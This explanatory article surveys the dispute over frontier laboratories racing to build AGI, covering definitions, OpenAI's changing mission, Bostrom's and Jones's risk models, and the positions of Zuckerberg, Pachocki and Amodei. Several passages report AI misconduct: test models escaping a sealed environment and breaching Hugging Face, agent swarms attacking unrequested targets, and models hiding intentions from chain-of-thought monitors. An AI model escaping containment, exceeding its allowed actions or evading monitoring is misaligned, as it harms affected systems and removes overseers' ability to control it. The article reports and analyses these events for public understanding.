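# Artificial General Intelligence as the Goal of Frontier Laboratories, and the Dispute over Racing to Build It

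## What AGI means and how it became the laboratories' aim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most of what people can do with their minds. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. People call OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a handful of other companies frontier laboratories because they train the most capable general AI models. Most of these companies have said they intend to build AGI or something beyond it. Governments, scientists and the laboratories' own staff disagree about whether they should, and how fast. The dispute is harder to follow because those involved use the same few words in different senses.

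### Two definitions of AGI

The best-known definition of AGI is in the Charter that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted in 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is an economic test, based on how much of the work people do for money the machine does better.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human abilities behind most modern clinical intelligence tests. They score a system on ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, a weighting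 they admit is one of many possible, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) a score of 27% and GPT-5 (2025) a score of 57%. Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories.

A system could pass OpenAI's economic test and fail this cognitive one. Suppose a company sells an AI that does most paid work, such as drafting contracts, preparing tax returns, writing software and answering customers, better than the people who now do it for a living. The AI receives a set of documents at the start of each job, keeps them in working memory until the job is done, and then loses everything. A user who gives it her name on Monday has to give it again on Tuesday. This system would be AGI by the economic test, but it could not score above 90% on the cognitive test. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90% overall and zero for memory storage as having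 a form of "amnesia".

They might well doubt that the forgetful system could get so far in the economy. They see feeding a model long documents as a workaround that fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. But OpenAI's definition requires only *most* valuable work, so a system could meet it while failing at many of these tasks. A machine with the full 100% could also fall short of OpenAI's definition. It would have the mind of a very able generalist, and an able generalist does not outperform patent lawyers at patent law or actuaries at pricing risk.

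### The other terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some laboratories now say they are building superintelligence rather than AGI.

An agent is an AI system that pursues goals by choosing and taking actions over many steps. For example, OpenAI's demonstration video for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, showed the model formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while it also searched for food and booked a tennis court, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

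Much of the skill of such agents comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens a model's behaviour when it gets a high score. An early success was DQN, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from only the raw screen pixels and an instruction to maximize the score. Laboratories now train language models in a similar way on tasks such as programming, where a computer can score the results.

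Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an alignment failure in which models it was testing escaped from a sealed-off test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI does much of the work of building the next, more capable AI. Parts of the loop already exist. OpenAI has said that Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, expected in their June plan, *Built for broad benefit*, that by March 2028 AI systems might do a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve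 the name "recursive AI" for a system that runs all of AI research and development with no human input. They think it could lead to superintelligence, which is why the two ideas often appear together.

### The founding aims

The term AGI is older than any of these companies. Mark Gubrud proposed an early definition in 1997, when writing about nanotechnology and international security. DeepMind later made building general intelligence its business plan. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in November 2010. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* recounts a talk Hassabis gave near San Francisco a few months earlier on different approaches to building AGI. According to the EA Forum's *DeepMind* entry, the company's mission was to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its other AI laboratory,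 Google Brain, in 2023.

OpenAI (2015) announced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. Its goal was "to advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity", free of any need to earn a financial return. The founders wrote of "human-level AI" rather than AGI. They said that its potential benefit and harm were both hard to imagine, and concluded that when it came within reach there should be a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were the co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever the research director, Greg Brockman the chief technology officer, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, an adviser. Musk and Sutskever have since started rival laboratories, and Bengio has become a leading critic of the kind of system these laboratories are building.

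One phrase in OpenAI's announcement has since changed. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement the day it was made, and in that copy the founders wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The sentence on OpenAI's page now ends "as possible".

OpenAI's 2018 Charter put AGI at the centre and contained an unusual promise. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI repeated the commitment in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, citing it as evidence that the company's incentives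 pointed towards a good outcome. It is hard to say how much the promise could have bound anyone, because the Charter named no outside judge of which projects were value-aligned or how close they were to AGI. In the same document, OpenAI also committed itself to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it believed that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

### How OpenAI reworded its mission

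As an American non-profit, OpenAI had to state its mission in its tax return each year. The tax authority can use that statement to judge whether an organization still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026) extracted the wording from every return for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

| Tax year | Wording or change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | To "advance digital intelligence" for the benefit of "humanity as a whole", without a need for financial return; to help the world build safe AI; to share plans openly |
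| 2018 | Drops the passage on working as part of a larger community and sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Shortens "humanity as a whole" to "humanity" |
| 2021 | Replaces "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; OpenAI will now develop and deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cuts everything to one sentence: the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

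The last change drew the most attention, because it removed both the reference to safety and the freedom from the need for financial return in the year before OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company. The word "safely" had appeared only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, not in every earlier filing as Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, though every filing before 2024 did mention "safe AI technology". OpenAI explained that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, replied that with no mention of safety in the mission, it would be hard to hold the company's boards accountable for it. The new sentence repeats the opening of the Charter's mission statement but omits the definition of AGI and the next line, in which OpenAI undertakes to build AGI that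 is "safe and beneficial".

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which kept the one-sentence mission and added five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The term AGI appears twice in it, compared with twelve times in the Charter. Altman's main concern was who would hold the technology. He wrote that a few companies might control superintelligence, or people might hold it in a decentralized way, and that OpenAI preferred the latter. Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the promise to stop competing is missing. In the closest equivalent, Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. He does not specify what would trigger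 this cooperation or commit OpenAI to stepping aside.

### The laboratories that followed

Anthropic grew out of OpenAI. Dario Amodei left in December 2020, and 14 other researchers, including his sister Daniela, eventually joined him at the new company, according to Contrary Research. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its board weigh a stated mission against profit. Willison (2026) found two wordings of its legal purpose in its incorporation papers, neither of which includes AGI. In 2021 the purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement, and later versions replaced that last part with "the long term benefit of humanity".

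By early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the pace of AI development had begun to alarm people outside the companies and some inside them. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Bengio and Musk. No leading laboratory stopped training in response, and in July Musk announced his own laboratory, xAI, whose stated aim was to understand the true nature of the universe.

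Most of the newer entrants have aimed past AGI, at superintelligence. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which announced that safe superintelligence would be its only goal and product. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that "developing superintelligence is now in sight" (reported in SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta's vision for AI superintelligence*, 2025), and he committed his company to building "personal superintelligence that empowers everyone". OpenAI's plan of June 2026 similarly offers "a personal AGI" to everyone on Earth.

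### The announcement that AGI had arrived

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman, by then its president, told reporters he believed the company had reached AGI. "I think we're there," he said, though he left others to decide (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Within days Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). According to Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, Huang made the claim in a post on X that also mentioned the Nvidia hardware behind Astra, and AI researchers continued to debate whether it was true. Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. OpenAI had used more than 100,000 graphics chips for the training run, and TechSpot's *Jensen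 Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year.

It is unclear which definition Brockman had in mind. Constantin gave OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), published six days later, gave the economic definition. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduced these remarks from another outlet's report.

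He could be vague because, as he pointed out, the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, as it had been under an earlier agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that the two companies had considered AGI to be an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit, and object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent at all. The old Charter promise also depended on the definition. It applied only if someone else came close to AGI before OpenAI did, so it can no longer apply if OpenAI has already reached AGI.

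The definition of AGI can affect more than contracts. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that whoever sets the definition also determines when anyone can say that AGI has arrived, and that this moment moves company valuations and triggers or defers regulation. The paper tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on a human-style profile of abilities, the efficiency of learning new skills, or graded levels of capability. Under the economic definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not apply to Astra. The disagreement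 between definitions is likely to last longer, because better models do not settle which of these things people should measure.

### Five positions

The dispute over what the laboratories should do next continues without an agreed definition of AGI, and much of it now concerns superintelligence and recursive self-improvement (RSI). Some people want the laboratories to build as fast as they can, because they expect great benefits and fear what would happen if a rival, above all China, built such systems first. Others, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in 2026 essays, want to keep building at the frontier while limiting how fast capabilities grow, so that safety work can keep up. Bengio wants powerful, non-agentic systems that can explain and predict the world but have no goals of their own. Others would ban the development of superintelligence until its builders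 can show that it is safe. Some critics reject AGI as a goal even if it could be built safely.

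## The case for building AGI as fast as possible

People who want the laboratories to build AGI quickly argue that delay costs lives, that defenders need strong AI because attackers will have it, and that powerful AI is safest when everyone can use it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta makes this case more openly than any other laboratory head. He published a short version in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July 2026 and the full version, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, two weeks later. OpenAI shares many of his premises but leaves more room for slowing down. The plan that Altman and Pachocki published in June aims for an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth. It also calls for an international organization that could help the world slow frontier development "when needed".

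### The cost of delay

Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity, which reached rural America in the 1920s. By the end of the century Americans lived about 23 years longer, and the two men attribute a good part of that gain to electricity and the technologies it made possible. They expect AI to speed up science in the same way. They also want an automated researcher for safety, because they think alignment is a hard research problem that people will not solve fast enough without AI's help. Zuckerberg and his wife set out years ago to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects this to happen much sooner.

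There is already good evidence that AI can speed up some kinds of research. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra produced advances on ten major open problems, in fields from geometry to lattice cryptography. Progress in medicine will probably be slower, because new drugs have to go through trials in people, while a computer can check a proof.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom turns these hopes into a formal argument. Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI risk, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient, who will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

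His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years on average. If a launch has a probability *p* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *p* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

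Most opponents of speed want to delay superintelligence rather than give it up forever, so when to build it matters more than whether to build it. In Bostrom's second model, waiting lets safety researchers reduce the risk, but some people die before the launch. Suppose safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year. The table shows how many of every 100 people alive today would survive to benefit, at two death rates.

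| Risk now | Risk after a year | Launch now | Wait a year (2.5% die) | Wait a year (0.76% die) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 95.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| 10% | 9% | 90.0 | 88.7 | 90.3 |
| 50% | 45% | 50.0 | 53.6 | 54.6 |

In Bostrom's model, launching AGI as soon as possible is best if doing so has a 5% chance of killing everyone. If that chance is 50%, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the chance would still be 19%.

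At a risk of 10%, whether to delay AGI depends on the death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5% a year, because he assumes that a person with 40 years left has the same one-in-forty chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population, because most people alive today are not old and will die decades from now. His model therefore overstates the number of deaths during a short delay about threefold, and at the real death rate it is better to wait.

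Bostrom's conclusion is more cautious than the 97% figure suggests. He thinks researchers will learn most about the safety of an AGI once they have one to study, so he favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing, perhaps for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A race makes the later pause harder. Bostrom accepts that a leading company can pause only until a competitor catches up, and that present leads are a few months.

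He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or to the military. Computer chips might keep improving while AI development stood still, making progress more explosive when it resumed.

Some people have more to gain than others from building AGI quickly. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose if it goes badly, and many of them will not live long enough to benefit from a safer but later AGI. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country has more reason to wait. The case for speed is stronger if a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as many moral theories recommend.

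One reply to the argument is that the benefits don't require superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, argued in response to Zuckerberg that "controllable AI tools" could bring scientific breakthroughs, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Bengio hopes for similar breakthroughs from AI without goals of its own. If they are right, delay would do much less harm, because patients would get many of the cures anyway. Bostrom agrees that if effective anti-ageing treatments came before AGI, it could be best to wait much longer.

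### How much risk growth can justify

Economic growth justifies much less risk than longer life does. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines a society deciding how long to run an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing human extinction. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Jones shows that the society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

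How rich people must become before they stop depends on how quickly they lose interest in extra money. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's level. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c*. This reaches ten when people are 55 times as rich as today, after 40 years of growth and a one-in-three chance of extinction. But economists often assume that well-being approaches a limit as people get richer. In one standard version, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1, which reaches ten when people are only 57% richer. They would stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk of extinction. If the AI were twice as dangerous, with a 2% risk each year, they should never switch it on under either assumption.

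Jones also considers an AI whose entire extinction risk comes at once. If well-being levels off as wealth grows, 10% growth would justify at most a 4.9% chance of extinction, and even infinite wealth would justify only 7.1%. If the AI also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, 10% growth would justify a 29% chance. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that a planner who is fairly averse to risk will tolerate very little chance of extinction, however fast the economy grows. The argument for taking large risks therefore depends on a forecast that AI will greatly extend human life.

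### If future generations count

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive now. With about 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk means 82 million deaths on average. At most 62 million people would die because of a year's delay. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile for people alive now if it lowers the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

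If 100 people will be born for every person alive today, the loss from extinction would be about 100 times as large, because none of those people would exist. The loss from a year's delay would stay the same, because they would still be born, into a world that already had AGI. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 13,000. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best if they reduced that risk.

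Jones calculates that if AI halves the death rate, a society that hardly discounts the future should accept a risk of about 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result depends on his model's assumption that society must use AI now or never. If it could build a safer AI later, nearly all of those generations would still get their longer lives. Jones agrees that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk.

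Some critics reject Bostrom's reasoning even for people alive today. Bostrom allows in a footnote that *p* can mean the expected share of humanity that dies, rather than the chance that everyone does. Under the simple model, it would then be worth killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years each, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Most people would find that monstrous. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a call for acceleration, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

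A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the paper's focus on existing people as one part of a fuller ethics, and argues that this part is worth studying separately. That is reasonable, and governments rarely give much weight to people who may be born centuries from now. But with this focus, the paper cannot show that speed is best overall.

### Defence against other people's AI

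The defensive argument for speed is that dangerous AI will spread whatever careful developers do, so defenders need AI at least as strong as the attackers', and need it first. According to Axios, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance in July 2026, and anyone could download and modify it. Supporters of speed add that China will not stop developing AI.

Altman wants to use AI to develop countermeasures that work against any pathogen, and to repair weaknesses in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Zuckerberg thinks defenders have a lasting advantage because police forces and armies have more resources than criminals, and so will be able to run the same models with more computing power. He argues that no system would be safe if only one person had a superhuman AI hacker, but that if everyone had one, people would find and fix the flaws. He points out that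 Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch its systems after its security breach.

The Trump administration made a similar argument about nations. A January 2025 executive order aimed to preserve American dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Zuckerberg agrees and warns that delaying American releases "even by a month" could put the American lead at risk.

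But what works for software may not work for biology. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine takes much longer to test, make and distribute. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a disaster that people cannot learn from and correct, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg answers that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would control dangerous materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change course if harmful cases appeared. This reply is weak because the first harmful case could be the pandemic.

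The Hugging Face breach is also an awkward example for his side because the attackers were OpenAI's own models, not criminals or a foreign government. The companies racing to build stronger defences also create some of the threats.

The argument from defence supports giving defenders strong AI early more than it supports giving it to everyone quickly. Zuckerberg proposes that laboratories give the government unfinished models during training, along with engineers to help secure important systems. He thinks this would avoid most delays, but he accepts that the government may need "some period of advantage", and that a laboratory with a lead of more than a few months might do better to take more time. Axios reported that by the summer of 2026 the administration was preparing a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models.

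### Wide access as a check on power

Zuckerberg wrote in his July article that "the defining question of our age" is who will have access to superintelligence, not whether it will exist (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). He argues that no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, because people want incompatible things and it would have to put some people's values above others'. He would rather give everyone an AI that serves their own goals, so that people can check one another as they do in markets and democracies. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but he thinks the courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one.

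Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous course is for the leading laboratories to train powerful systems and keep them to themselves. Altman and Pachocki also believe that concentrated power makes societies fragile and that sharing it makes them more resilient. This is an argument for speed because a laboratory that delays a release still keeps the model for its own use.

But using a company's AI is different from controlling it. OpenAI sells access to models that it runs itself, so it could restrict or withdraw a customer's "personal AGI". Meta promises a private mode and more open models, which would give people more independence. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open models, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even open ones.

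More fundamentally, the balance of power works only if people control their AI. Platformer criticizes Zuckerberg for treating safety as a question of who has AI rather than whether anyone can control it. Giving everyone an agent multiplies the danger if the agents are unreliable.

Zuckerberg replies that people will not trust an agent with their private lives unless it serves their interests. He concludes that if billions of people use such agents and examine what they do, the industry will have solved alignment. Such wide use would show that people trust their agents, but it would not prove alignment, because an agent that behaves well in daily life could still behave badly when the stakes are higher or nobody is watching.

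Recursive self-improvement is an even harder problem for Zuckerberg's theory, as he partly acknowledges. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. With only 1% of the world's computing capacity, that system would match everyone else combined. His solution is to build so much computing capacity that most of the intelligence still serves people's own goals. That would work only if everyone else got the same improvements soon enough. He expects laboratories to copy one another's innovations within months, but he also considers a two-month lead "incredibly valuable".

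### The speakers' interest in speed

The people who make these arguments stand to profit from speed. OpenAI published its June plan on the day it filed confidentially to go public, according to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. Zuckerberg's July article appeared two days before Meta reported that its free cash flow had fallen by 91%, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, observes that Zuckerberg's proposals closely match Meta's interests. The proposals include faster approval for data centres, fewer restrictions on training data, and freedom to train on the outputs of competitors' models. Zuckerberg's full essay never mentions advertising, which brings Meta $59.36 billion a quarter, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's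 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*.

Self-interest does not make the arguments for speed false. Bostrom does not run an AI company, and Lane supports open models despite calling Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day". Self-interest matters more in judging the risk, since the case for speed can hold if the risk is 5% and fail if it is 50%. Even people who agree on the risk may disagree about whether to accept it. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that AI entrepreneurs may be more willing to gamble than the average person. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) similarly found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

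Zuckerberg agrees that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to release superintelligence. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and to review whether each release meets them. This is a real but limited check, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the board.

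## The case for staying at the frontier while slowing it

Dario Amodei shares most of the hopes behind the case for speed. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But since September 2026 he has argued that the laboratories, including Anthropic, should improve their models more slowly, though he does not want Anthropic to stop building or fall behind its competitors. People who take this position think a careful company does more good at the frontier than outside it, and should use its place there to press for limits on everyone, including itself.

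### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy the "race to the top" and explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) how it should work. Anthropic builds powerful models carefully and publishes its safety techniques, which other companies can adopt. Its good practices attract talented researchers, and competitors copy those practices to avoid losing people. Its published risk analyses help outsiders oversee the whole industry. If all this works, the total risk from AI is lower than it would be without Anthropic.

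Amodei's main example is hiring. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

Amodei says the aim of a "race to the top" is to show that responsible practices are possible and to let market pressure spread them. He rejects the idea that Anthropic is hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The phrase is easy to misread. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026) took it to mean building the most powerful AI first, so that a safety-conscious laboratory sets the norms for the rest. Semafor used it for the competition that Hassabis thinks is making AI more dangerous.

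He admits "a real tension". A leading company has more influence over the others, but it also speeds up the field. Bostrom's model gives a rough idea of the tradeoff. Suppose a year of safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and Anthropic's presence brings superintelligence forward by a year. The practices that others copy from Anthropic must then cut the risk by more than a tenth for its presence to reduce the risk overall.

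Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy, citing times when the company gave up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. His evidence that competitors copy Anthropic is mostly his own experience of recruiting. It suggests that competitors notice what applicants care about, but it does not show that they have made their models safer.

### The first calls for a slower pace

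At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he would prefer to go slightly more slowly so that society could adapt. He added that this would take international coordination, which world politics made extremely difficult. On the Forum's podcast, he called the time after AGI arrives "uncharted territory".

In June Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing most of the new code in its codebase, and warned that the world had no way to control the pace of this acceleration if it kept compounding. Altman and Pachocki called for an international body about a week after a similar statement from Anthropic, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. None of them could count on governments to act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in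 *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

In *A framework for frontier AI and the dawning of a new age*, a July essay for the DeepMind Institute, Hassabis proposed an American standards body to vet frontier models before release. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reported that he based the body on FINRA, the organization through which American stockbrokers regulate their own industry under government supervision. Laboratories would share each new model with the body 30 days before launch. Semafor reported that the laboratories could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks.

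Two weeks later, on 28 July, employees of the frontier laboratories published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Society might need "the option to buy time", they said, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request was for the US government to back international work on the technical tools and forms of governance that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

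The AI workers did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support. Nolan's experts explained that a company acting alone would risk losing ground to less cautious competitors, so the laboratories wanted a neutral party to verify that everyone was slowing down at once.

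*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the first day's list, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total passed 1,200 the next day. Amodei, Pachocki, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao all signed. Zhao's boss, Zuckerberg, published his case for speed the same day. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies.

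Some signatories wanted to go further than the statement. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, called the competition a "deadly race" in a personal comment and said people must coordinate to slow it if they are to survive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. His comment points to the statement's main weakness, that it committed its signatories to nothing. The following day, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but he gave no date or limit either.

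### Pachocki's doubts about alignment and monitoring

On 6 September, three days after the release of Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist gave a technical argument for slowing down. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) distinguishes goal alignment, which means trying to do what someone has asked, from value alignment, which means holding to broad principles and acting reasonably even when instructions conflict or the situation is new. Pachocki is more worried about value alignment, because models increasingly work in situations unlike those in their training.

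He describes two ways in which laboratories train for alignment. One is to reward good conduct during reinforcement learning, usually by having a second AI score the model's actions against a written set of rules. This works well on average but can fail in situations the training did not cover. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that clearly violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

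The other way is to build on the text from which a model first learns. That text includes many examples of decent behaviour, and developers can add more or steer the model towards them. But when developers later train the model hard on difficult tasks, it can learn to twist reasoning that still sounds aligned into a justification for whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model.

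Researchers have no good theory of how training carries over to new situations, so they depend on watching what models do. OpenAI's main tool is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. During training, OpenAI scores the outcome but tries not to score the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning.

Pachocki reports that this tool is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He thinks researchers may find remedies, perhaps by training monitors that read a network's internal activity. But he concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient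 degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

Pachocki accepts that defence against other people's AI is a strong reason to train smarter models quickly, but he calls racing at all costs absurd. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will be common until the industry has shared safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

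Pachocki's essay is persuasive partly because he admits, against his employer's interest, that its main safety tool is becoming less effective. But if safety research needs better models, slowing the models may slow the research too. Pachocki observes that progress in alignment has usually come with progress in AI generally. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only because OpenAI had built models that reason in words. He would deal with this problem by directing automated AI research towards safety, which makes his plan depend on the same process he wants to slow. OpenAI is concentrating on automated research anyway, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

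### Amodei's plan for pacing

Six days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments had changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The breach did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic and others had had similar, less severe incidents, so he did not treat the breach as OpenAI's failure alone.

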